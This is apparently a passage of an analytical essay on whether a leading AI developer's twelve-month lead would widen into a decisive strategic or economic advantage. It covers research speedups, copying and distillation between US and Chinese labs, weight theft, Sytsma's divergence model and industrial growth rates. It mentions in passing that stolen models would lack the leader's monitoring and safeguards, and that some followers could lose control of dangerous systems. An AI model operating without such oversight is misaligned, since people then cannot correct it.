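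Even a perfect measure of task length would leave out most of what makes a developer powerful. Suppose the leader's model can complete tasks that take an expert 30 hours, and a follower's model can complete tasks that take 3. If breaking into a certain control system takes an expert 2 hours, both models can probably do it, and the leader's advantage matters little. If it takes 20 hours, only the leader's model has a good chance. The same tenfold difference can therefore be unimportant or decisive, depending on the task and the defences. Power also depends on how many copies of its model a developer can run, how reliable they are, and what factories, weapons and allies it has.

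### Reasons to expect a slower conversion

The simplest reason to doubt a large gap is that AI research needs experiments, which take time and chips. If a project spends half its time writing code and half waiting for experiments, and AI writes the code 100 times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.005 of the original time, so it goes only about twice as fast. For a fivefold speedup, coding would have to take up about 81% of the time originally.

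Kokotajlo and Lifland accept this point. They expect a superhuman coder to speed up coding about a hundredfold but algorithmic progress only fivefold. They also expect AI to use chips more efficiently by planning better and smaller experiments. Davidson and Houlden assume that extra research labour can always partly make up for a fixed supply of chips. If that stops being true beyond some point, adding more labour would barely speed up the leader.

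Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett have doubted that a software intelligence explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. By the yardstick used above, that is worth about one extra year of progress. If a leader one year ahead went through such a burst and then returned to its normal pace, its lead would grow to at most two years of progress, then shrink back to one year after the follower had its own burst.

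Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the evidence from Anthropic has weakened the strongest version of this argument. AI labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress without a matching acceleration in computing, which shouldn't have been possible if chips were already the limit. Chips could still become the limit later, because some algorithms may work only at larger scales, and researchers would need larger training runs to discover their value. Davidson concludes that acceleration after full automation is now more likely but "far from inevitable". Without that acceleration, automation would still make progress two to three times as fast, so a twelve-month lag would equal two to three years of progress at the earlier pace.

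Institutions are a separate limit. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will set the pace of change in society. One of their examples is medicine, where clinical trials take years however quickly AI discovers drugs. If the leader's drug enters a five-year trial in January and the follower's equivalent enters one the following January, patients get them a year apart, so the lag has not grown, although the leader may have more drugs in testing.

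The same applies to submarines and power stations, though not to cyberattacks. Institutions can also change. Kapoor and colleagues want to make drug testing faster, and a government that feared losing a war might drop many of its rules. Their argument is best taken as a reason to expect a large gap in software some time before a large gap in the physical world.

They also doubt that AI is close to doing open-ended research. In their own tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws a different lesson from recent advances in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Automation would then compress so much progress into one year that AI would match the best experts in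 every field by 2030. The disagreement is partly about whether AI research is more like proving a theorem, which a computer can check, or choosing a research topic, which may take years to judge.

Informed people still disagree widely about when takeoff will happen. In a November 2026 debate reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. These forecasts are about when the explosion comes, so they are little help in estimating how much the leader would gain in its first year. A takeoff in 2040 could still be fast, but a later date would give followers more time to reduce their lag before it starts to matter so much.

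The most defensible estimate of the gap in AI research at twelve months seems to be two to four years of progress, though ten years is a real possibility. The low end follows from speedups METR has already observed, while everything above it depends on acceleration nobody has yet seen. The gap should open more slowly in anything that needs construction, testing or official approval. The table gives the gap for a follower that retraces the leader's path, in years of progress at the earlier rate.

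| Assumption about the leader | Gap at a twelve-month lag | Gap a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Pace stays normal | 1 year | 1 year |
| Pace stays at twice normal, close to METR's estimate for Anthropic | 2 years | 2 years |
| Pace stays at three times normal | 3 years | 3 years |
| Pace stays at ten times normal | 10 years | 10 years |
| Pace doubles every three months, from 1 to 16, and keeps doubling | 5.4 years | far larger |
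| Pace doubles every three months, from 1 to 16, then progress stops | 5.4 years | none |
| A burst worth one factor of ten, then normal pace | up to 2 years | 1 year |
| Davidson and Houlden's middle values, with no new chips | about 2.8 years | about 0.4 years |
| *AI 2027* takeoff, on Davidson's reading | more than 6 years | depends on when the leader reaches a limit |

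## Whether followers can catch up by copying

Real followers copy, so they should fall less far behind than those figures suggest for a follower that has to rediscover everything itself. Kokotajlo at first underestimated how much copying helps. In his 2019 model of projects that publish or hoard their discoveries, the leader's hoard keeps growing, and its lead grows with it. A few months later he noticed that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time, a mistake he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage).

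Suppose nobody publishes anything. The leader has 200 ideas, the follower has 100, and each project's stock doubles every year. After two years they have 800 and 400. The leader's advantage has grown from 100 ideas to 400, but the follower is still one year behind. Kokotajlo compares the projects to identical cars that join a highway by the same ramp, three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

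Now suppose the leader gets 90% of its new ideas from public sources. In a normal year it gains 100 ideas, 90 of them public and 10 its own. The follower gains the same 90 and finds 9 more. If the leader starts 100 ideas ahead, its lead is about a year. Then everyone's research speeds up tenfold. Over the next year the leader gains 1,000 ideas and the follower gains 990, so the lead grows to 110 ideas. But the follower now needs only about six weeks to gain 110 ideas.

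The leader would have to be about 990 ideas ahead to stay a full year ahead. Kokotajlo says that keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as it was to turn a three-year lead into a thirty-year one in the twentieth century. A leader could offset this by attracting talent and investment, learning from having more users, and lobbying for rules that keep competitors out. But Kokotajlo thought these advantages would have to be very strong, and he accepted that his main argument had failed.

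He may have conceded too much, because a leader that has automated its research would presumably make more of its discoveries itself and publish fewer of them. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. If 30% of the leader's new ideas in the example above are its own, it gains 1,000 ideas while the follower gains 700 public ones and 90 of its own. The leader is then less than five months ahead, but its lead in ideas triples to 310.

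A reader asked Kokotajlo whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas anyway, and he answered "Maybe." That lead is close to what earlier sections call the capability gap, and the outcome of a war or a cyberattack depends on what each side can do at the time. If the ability to dominate does depend on the lead in ideas, the example of the two cars offers a follower little comfort when everyone hoards ideas. A follower does much better if most ideas are public, because then neither kind of lead grows much.

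### Copying at human speed or at machine speed

The example also assumes that the follower can use a public idea as soon as it appears. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Davidson debated how well copying would work if the leader were moving 100 times as fast as normal. They were discussing whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, but the same questions arise for companies.

Kokotajlo argued that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. Engineers have to buy the leader's new product, take it apart, work out how it was made and adapt their own factories. This would take them about as long during a takeoff as it does now, and the product would be obsolete by the time they finished. He also expected leaks to stop, because once AIs do the research, no employee will know the latest methods and be able to sell them or take them to a new job. Human spies can't join a workforce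 of AIs, and the leader's systems should be good at keeping hackers out.

Davidson replied that a copier does the same kind of work as an inventor but starts with clues, such as the product itself or a public demonstration, so if AI makes inventing 100 times as fast, it should do the same for copying. He also suspected that spies and hackers account for only a small part of how AI techniques spread today. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published a graph showing that the model did better when given more computing power to think. Davidson thought that competitors probably learned more from the graph and from the model being on sale than from spying.

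Davidson was thinking of followers as countries with AI about as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo was thinking of human engineers. Kokotajlo agreed that if Germany, France and Brazil each had a superintelligent workforce, ideas might spread almost 100 times as fast. Davidson agreed that in a takeoff like the one in *AI 2027*, followers whose AI was six months behind might well reverse-engineer too slowly to catch up. The main question is therefore how capable the follower's own AI is.

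This can be put as a formula. Suppose people would need *D* months to copy an invention, and the follower's AI makes copying *F* times as fast. If the leader is progressing at *L* times the normal pace, then while the follower is copying, the leader makes

D × L / F months of normal progress.

If human engineers need a year to copy the leader's work and the leader moves at 100 times the normal pace, the followers will be 100 years of normal progress behind when they finish. If AI makes their engineers 10 times as fast, they will be 10 years behind. If it makes them 100 times as fast, they will be one year behind, which is no worse than today.

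*F* is probably small for a follower twelve months behind. METR found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, which suggests that *F* is around 2 for a developer that hasn't automated its research. This follower would need three months to copy a method that would take people alone six. In those three months, the leader would make two years of software progress at Davidson and Houlden's median speedup of 8, or about 62 years at the speedup of 250 that *AI 2027*'s forecast gives for November 2027.

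With Davidson and Houlden's middle values, a follower that copied nothing would be about five and a half years of software progress behind by the end of the first year. Copying methods two years of software progress late would therefore still help it, but copying them sixty-two years late would not. The follower might do somewhat better than the formula suggests, since it doesn't have to copy every step. If the leader goes through ten methods in a year, the follower needs only the tenth, provided it can understand that one without the other nine.

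Copying also gets easier again when the leader slows down. Davidson pointed out that once the software intelligence explosion ends, other countries will have AI about as good as the leader's and may have years to copy its machines and factories. Kokotajlo doubted that the leader would leave them alone for that long. If the leader saw that a rival would match its AI in six months, it would look for a way to stop the rival, with superintelligent help.

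Even human developers can copy a system quickly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had made little public. Several developers matched o1's reasoning within months, sometimes with several times less computing. Knowing that something is possible may be enough to make competitors put serious effort into it, and a leader that sells its products can hardly keep that secret. But seven months is more than half of a twelve-month lead, so copying at this speed would be far too slow in a fast takeoff.

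### Using the leader's model to build the next one

A follower might not need capable AI of its own if it can use the leader's. The economics researcher Parker Whitfill has used this possibility to question whether self-improving AI would secure the leader's position. If OpenAI's GPT-6 trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8, a fast follower could use GPT-8 to train its own equivalent of GPT-9 without paying for the research behind GPT-7 and GPT-8.

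Whitfill suggests that this could put the follower in front, which seems too strong, because OpenAI also has GPT-8 and had it first. Suppose OpenAI finishes GPT-8 in January and releases it in March, and either company needs three months to build the next model with it. OpenAI finishes the next model in April and the follower finishes in June. The follower is then two months behind, which is how long OpenAI kept GPT-8 to itself. That is a large improvement for a company that was twelve months behind, but it requires the follower to have as many chips as OpenAI and use them just as well.

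However, the leader can refuse to release GPT-8. It could use its best models only for its own research and sell weaker ones, or sell models that are very good at a few narrow tasks. Anthropic was already keeping one model in-house in August 2026. The leader would give up some revenue, but it could probably afford to if its lead lasted only a year or so.

A leader that does release its best model can limit how much outsiders use it. This should work fairly well against a follower that wants to run a research department on the leader's model, because thousands of automated researchers working around the clock would need a lot of computing power, which the leader supplies. The leader can also hide the model's reasoning, as OpenAI does, so that competitors have less to learn from.

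Legal restrictions look weaker. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic's terms require permission. But a company in another country may have little reason to fear a lawsuit, and training a model on another model's answers takes much less access to that model than using it to run a research department.

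### The distillation dispute

A follower can distil a stronger model using only its answers. Distillation in the strict sense uses the probabilities that the stronger model gives to each possible next word, but Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that companies selling access to a model don't reveal enough information for that. Distilling from answers doesn't take a huge amount of data. Epoch AI estimates that around 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

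The second figure comes from Anthropic, which on February 23, 2026 accused three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Fudan University, 2026). On September 8, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It describes distillation as the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and says it makes their development significantly faster and cheaper.

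According to the agencies, the companies reached American models through a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations", which get around the ban on users in China. Teams of developers also shared premium subscriptions. When an American company blocked one route, software switched automatically to another.

The agencies give better evidence that copying was widespread than that it was decisive. They say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. But Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Moonshot launched K3 in July, so this data probably affected only the last stages of K3's training. The agencies also say DeepSeek collected data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models DeepSeek copied includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models,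 but they don't say so.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report for the state-run Global Times that the ministry's spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. American developers do borrow from China, though more openly. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open-weight models.

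Both governments have an interest in how much distillation matters, so evidence from other sources is useful. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for the article AsiaOne published. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of o1's answers and translated them, producing 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to a company short of chips because it pays for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it.

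An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kyle Chan took a similar view in testimony to a US House committee in April, pointing to original research that Chinese developers had published and American researchers respected.

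The most detailed case against the official's view is *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI developer Zyphra. Distilled answers mostly give a model a good starting point. The big improvements come afterwards, when the model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes and failures. The hard parts of that stage are building varied problems and scoring the attempts reliably, and nobody can copy those from a chatbot's answers. DeepSeek has also successfully trained a reasoning model without distilled examples, though less efficiently.

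The same researcher argues that American developers get similar material by paying human experts to write out their reasoning, and that Chinese developers could do the same, but copying a model is cheaper. Zyphra uses distillation, so the researcher knows the technique well but also has a reason to defend it.

### How many months distillation is worth

Epoch AI guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation reduces the computing a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a smaller model with 32 billion parameters, the copy scored 94.3% on a set of mathematics problems, against R1's 97.3%, and 62.1% on difficult science questions, against R1's 71.5%. A copy with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9% on the mathematics but only 33.8% on the science. Narrow skills therefore seem much easier to copy than broad ability.

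In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a developer with equally good methods but a tenth of the leader's computing would be about twelve months behind. If distillation cut the computing it needed fourfold, the gap would shrink to a factor of 2.5, or just under five months. Epoch AI has measured an average lag of seven months for Chinese models since 2023, which falls between these two estimates.

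By this rough calculation, distillation could keep a follower five months behind the leader instead of twelve. That would make it very important, even if it isn't the core of any company's strategy. But the "fourfold" figure is a guess, and a follower that lost access would look for substitutes. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a cut-off would cause only a temporary setback, mainly for independent developers, because large companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of their own data.

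Distillation helps a follower approach the leader but not pass it. This matters if the leader slows down, for example to work on safety. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide China's AI capability into what it produces at home and what it gets from the United States through channels such as chip smuggling, distillation and espionage. If the leader stopped improving, or stopped releasing its best models, a follower would have to continue on its homegrown ability alone. Its present lag is weak evidence of how fast it could advance that way.

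American companies can also make copying less useful. The security agencies recommend that companies detect suspicious accounts, share information about them, and subtly change the answers they give to suspected copiers. Changing the answers could add to the risk of uncontrolled systems, because a follower would train its model on answers that the leader had deliberately made worse and might not find out what the model had learned from them.

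### Catching up with chips

A follower can also catch up by having more chips, which it could use to run more AI researchers, more experiments and larger training runs. Suppose a follower starts twelve months late but gets through each stage of progress *k* times as fast as the leader did. It draws level

12 / (k − 1) months after it starts.

A follower that starts a year behind catches up in two years at 1.5 times the leader's speed, one year at twice the speed, and six months at three times. These times hold even if the leader accelerates, as long as the follower keeps the same speed advantage at every stage. In a fast takeoff, the leader could finish long before a slightly faster follower caught up.

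Doubling a developer's chips won't double its speed, so *k* will usually be much smaller than its advantage in chips. But a large enough advantage could outweigh a head start. In the 2025 discussion, Kokotajlo began an example in which Israel has a six-month lead and 5% of the world's computing power, while the United States has more than ten times as much. He then abandoned the example because he thought the United States would catch up quickly.

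Most current followers instead lack chips, which makes copied ideas less valuable to them. Some methods save more computing the larger the model is. Epoch AI gives the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, as an example. If a new method saves a factor of three on a follower's small training runs and a factor of ten on the leader's large ones, publishing it helps the follower but makes its disadvantage relative to the leader more than three times as large.

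A developer with few chips also finds it harder to test which ideas work. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more computing on experiments than on training their final models, which suggests that copying hasn't spared them much of the work. Having few chips encourages a company to find efficient methods, and DeepSeek has invented several, but the leader can copy those methods once they become public. Epoch notes that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living, so the leaders have an advantage in hiring as well.

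The leader's advantage shrinks when performance on a task has a natural limit. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Extra computing can't improve them much, so almost anyone can match the best ones. A follower could catch up in many useful skills while remaining far behind in AI research, where no such limit is apparent.

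Chinese developers will probably not overtake American ones in chips soon. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (July 2025), Blablová and Rahman found that Chinese hardware was improving quickly but still faced major bottlenecks. Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that the gap in capability was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production. It quoted Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, as saying that the gap may be widening. In November the American government announced further restrictions on chip sales to China. Smuggling and renting chips abroad could partly offset these limits. Even so, a follower with more chips than the leader is more likely to be another American company than a Chinese one.

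### Stealing the model itself

Stealing a model's weights, its trained parameters, is the fastest way to catch up. The thief needs only enough chips to run the model and doesn't have to understand how the leader trained it. If the model can do AI research, the thief immediately gets an automated research staff, and a twelve-month lag shrinks to almost nothing.

A follower that stole the leader's model wouldn't stay level unless it also had as many chips. In Davidson and Houlden's model, 900 times as much research labour makes progress about 8 times as fast. By the same relationship, a follower that can run only a tenth as many copies of the stolen AI works at about half the leader's speed. Its actual speed would probably be lower, since it would also have fewer chips for experiments. Even at half speed, it would need a year to get as far as the leader got in the six months after the theft.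 To keep up, it would have to steal again or find more chips.

Later thefts should be harder. Davidson agreed with Kokotajlo that spying and hacking would become less effective once AIs had replaced human researchers. A follower planning a theft therefore has good reason to act around the time the leader automates its research, when the model is extremely valuable but AI has had little time to improve the leader's security. If the leader protects its weights through that period, a follower twelve months behind will probably have to rely on released models, public ideas and its own chips.

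A thief that copied the leader's model would acquire any hidden flaws along with its abilities. It would lack the monitoring and other safeguards that the leader runs outside the model, and it might not have the staff to replace them.

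## Whether an early lead becomes lasting economic dominance

A follower could copy the leader's AI fairly well and still fall far behind economically if the leader's factories and robots multiplied fast enough in the meantime. In his speculative essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a leading country could become dominant this way without attacking anyone.

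Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and with equal growth rates it would still be about eight times the size in a century.

Davidson thinks this could change once AI automates physical as well as mental work. A country can't currently use its output to manufacture workers. With robots it could, and the new workers would produce more output, which would pay for more workers. Growth would then get faster as the economy got bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

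Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose the leader starts with twice the follower's output and a growth rate of 5% a year, compared with 2.5% for the follower. The leader's output is three times the follower's after 10 years, 11 times after 18 years, and 100 times about ten weeks before the end of year 20. The equation gives the leader infinite output at 20 years, so it must stop holding before then, but the lead could become enormous first.

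### What the leader would need

The equation treats each country as a closed economy. If all the other countries traded freely with one another, the leader's economy should be compared with their combined economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other three quarters could outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already produce more than that. The United States alone could conceivably do so too, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

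No country is self-sufficient, either. The United States couldn't make advanced chips alone without rediscovering much of what foreign companies know. Davidson thinks a leader might accept the loss of output from going without trade. If ending trade cut everyone's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and an economy that doubled every year would soon recover.

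The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that followers copy the leader, as Japan and China did when they caught up in the twentieth century. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales abroad. AI supplies cognitive labor, but most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. For example, an American AI might show German workers how to build robots in a German factory, and those robots would then build more robots there.

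Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. In the most likely version, America and its allies extend their export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in the United States might also try this. If this is right, the future of a developer behind the frontier depends heavily on its trading bloc. A German or Japanese developer twelve months behind could share in the growth, while a Chinese one might not.

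The lead might also be temporary, because others would catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. Davidson suggests that the leader could stay ahead by claiming resources in space, since only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. If a country with 90% of world output took 90% of the solar system's resources, it would keep its share of output even after the technology had spread.

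### A lead that feeds on itself

Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) uses a mathematical model to calculate how strong copying has to be to stop the leader from pulling away, which Davidson doesn't do. Sytsma defines a *decisive economic advantage* as a self-reinforcing lead that grows until none of the follower's feasible policies can restore the balance in time. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, it doesn't imply that the leader can conquer anyone.

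The model has two blocs and three gaps between them. The technology gap, x, is how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, z, is how much more widely the leader uses AI in its economy. The hardware gap, h, is how much more capacity it has to run AI. All three are natural logarithms, so 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much as the follower, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. With the symbols slightly simplified, the gaps change at these rates:

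dx/dt = φ + λ₁x + β × min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ × max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μy + λ₃h

Here y is the gap in income per person, and φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head start, which lasts for a set period and then fades. The other terms work as follows:

- **Technology.** The leader learns from using its AI (β), but only from AI it has the hardware to run. λ₁ is the effect of the technology gap on its own growth. If copying dominates, λ₁ is negative and the gap shrinks. At −0.14, it halves in about five years. If better AI helps the leader build still better AI, λ₁ can be positive, and the gap then widens by itself.
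- **Deployment.** Better AI encourages wider use (ρ), while the follower's businesses gradually catch up (λ₂, always negative). If the leader tries to use more AI than its hardware can run, the shortage holds it back (τ).
- **Hardware.** A richer leader spends more on chips and data centres (μ), while the follower builds its own (λ₃, always negative).

If investment responds quickly, the leader's advantage in income per person equals its technology advantage multiplied by its deployment advantage. A leader with a twofold advantage in each then has four times the follower's income per person. If investment responds slowly, the income gap takes longer to open.

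When hardware is plentiful and the head start has faded, the gaps close only if

λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ.

For the gap to close, catching up has to be stronger than self-reinforcement, and also stronger than the loop in which using AI improves it and better AI gets more use. In one of Sytsma's examples, AI progress stalls. λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1, so λ₁λ₂ (0.0625) exceeds βρ (0.005) and the follower catches up. In another, λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, but β and ρ are both 0.9. βρ (0.81) then exceeds λ₁λ₂ (0.04), and the gap widens even though the follower copies quickly.

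A shortage of hardware limits the leader, but a richer leader can buy more hardware. If λ₁ is negative, the gap still widens when

βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ).

In the second example, μ is 0.1 and λ₃ is −0.2, so the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. A follower that copies well could therefore still lose to a leader that keeps spending its extra income on chips.

### The simulated races

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Some ranges have a historical basis, such as the one for λ₂, which is based on how quickly people adopted smartphones. There was no precedent for β and ρ, so Sytsma drew them from the full range of 0 to 1. The table gives the outcomes after 20 years for three of the four head starts.

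| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap widens, but less than 100-fold | 100-fold income gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 12 months | fast | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 12 months | slow | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

To become 100 times as rich as the follower in 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. If it then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, the follower would need ten years' income to match one year of that spending.

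Runs in which the gap widens more slowly also count as a decisive economic advantage, even though the leader in these runs is on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. "Decisive" therefore means that the gap is widening, and is a poor guide to how far behind the follower is during those 20 years.

Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had a positive λ₁, which Sytsma treats as the sign of an intelligence explosion. These runs took about ten years on average to reach that gap. In a shorter article also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma adds that a few took only three years, and that the median for runs without an explosion was about 14.5 years. Nearly all the runs without an explosion reached the gap because the leader kept reinvesting in hardware. Even in the explosive runs, the follower usually had several years before the gap reached 100-fold.

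### Whether the follower can stop the divergence

Sytsma also tested two ways a follower could respond. Sytsma took each run that had ended in a 100-fold gap and restarted it from the moment the leader became five times as rich, this time with the follower responding. One response, *full-stack denial*, restricts the leader's supply of advanced chips and slows its research and construction. The other, *ecosystem containment*, uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

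| Follower's response | 100-fold gap avoided, with an intelligence explosion | 100-fold gap avoided, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Denial works badly in an explosion because it mostly affects deployment and hardware, while the gap grows from the technology itself. When strong denial failed to prevent a 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by only 1.3 years on average. Strong denial succeeded about 25% of the time if the follower acted much earlier.

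Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, but this fits the runs with an explosion better than those without one. Without an explosion, tripling the strength of denial raised the success rate from 30% to 93% with no change in timing. However, only 82 of the 4,000 runs reached a 100-fold gap without an explosion, so the high success rates come from a small and unusual group.

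It is also hard to see how a follower would carry out full-stack denial. The leading country now restricts chip sales to the follower. A follower already five times poorer could do the same to the leader only if it, or a friendly country, made something the leader couldn't easily replace.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

The simulation results depend heavily on λ₁, which Sytsma draws evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. About 62% of draws are positive, so most runs assume an intelligence explosion from the start. Of those roughly 2,500 runs, 1,942 (78%) reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500 or so. If λ₁ had only a 20% chance of being positive, about 20% of all runs would reach that gap instead of 51%.

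Sytsma writes that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions", which seems too strong. In the model, a positive λ₁ stays positive for all 20 years, whereas the software explosion in Davidson and Houlden's middle case begins to slow after about two months. The largest values of λ₁ also give impossible results. If λ₁ is 0.5 and the leader's AI starts 65% better than the follower's, self-reinforcement alone makes it about 10³² times better after ten years. Sytsma recognises that in a more realistic model the gap might level off at a very large size.

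The top of the range also comes from a calculation in which only the leader has automated its research. If the follower is twelve months behind, the calculation stops applying after a year, because both then have automated researchers.

About 20% of runs converge whatever the head start because the model is linear, so the size of the initial gap affects how soon the gap becomes large but not whether it eventually grows. A follower one month behind would diverge as surely as one two years behind. The twelve-month head start is a year in which outside advantages widen the gaps, which isn't quite the same as a twelve-month lag. If φ is 0.5, the leader's technology is about 65% better than the follower's by the end of that year.

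Sytsma acknowledges leaving out alliances, war and loss of control over AI. Allies could pool their income and hardware, and even a very poor follower could have nuclear weapons or lose control of a dangerous system.

The model is most useful for showing that copying the leader may not be enough to protect a follower, because the leader can spend its income on hardware and use that hardware to build better AI. It is much weaker evidence about how likely a 100-fold gap is.

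### How fast factories could multiply

An AI developer's lead becomes an industrial lead only as fast as the developer can build factories, machines and power stations. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated that speed from US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. The tables show how much machinery, steel and electricity it takes to make more of each. If robots did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made, physical output could double about once a year, or every 20 months if the economy reinvested half.

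Binder assumes no new technology beyond the AI and robots that replace workers. Growth is faster than today's because a new factory doesn't need workers. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour employee would pay for itself in six weeks.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect slower growth because of "weak links", the parts of the economy that improve least and hold back the rest. Binder replies that the people freed from automated tasks could do the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow about 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This addresses labour shortages better than it addresses limits from approvals, land or politics, which more workers wouldn't remove.

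Growth would be slower at first in any case, because today's economy makes very few robots. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and then again in two more. Part 2 of the technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, estimates in one simple calculation that the whole economy would take about five years to double for the first time, or about twelve if the country starts by investing only 0.1% of its output in automation.

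In *The industrial explosion*, a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar expect a faster start. AI would first direct human workers. They estimate that this could make workers twice as productive and organisations three times as effective, and double the number of manual workers, increasing physical output roughly tenfold over a few years. Robot factories could then copy themselves about once a year, and nanotechnology might later make the doublings much faster. The tenfold increase relies on human workers and existing factories, which followers also have.

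These speeds imply a gap between the leader's economy and a follower's. If the leader's industry doubles every d months, and a follower that starts at the same size takes the same path T months later, the leader produces 2^(T/d) times as much as the follower.

| Doubling time | Leader's production at a twelve-month lag |
|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.2 times the follower's |
| 2 years | 1.4 times |
| 1 year | 2 times |
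| 3 months | 16 times |
| 1 month | about 4,100 times |

A twelve-month lag would produce a 100-fold gap only if industry kept doubling in less than eight weeks. Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks may eventually be possible, but nobody has shown that industry would reach them within a year of research being automated.

A twofold lead could still matter in a war. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, includes the argument that twice a rival's output could mean 30 years of technological advantage. That would match the gap in Kokotajlo's comparison with the armies of 30 years earlier. But the yearly doublings in Binder's calculation involve no new inventions. They would give the leader twice as many machines of the same kind, which is worth much less than having machines 30 years more advanced.

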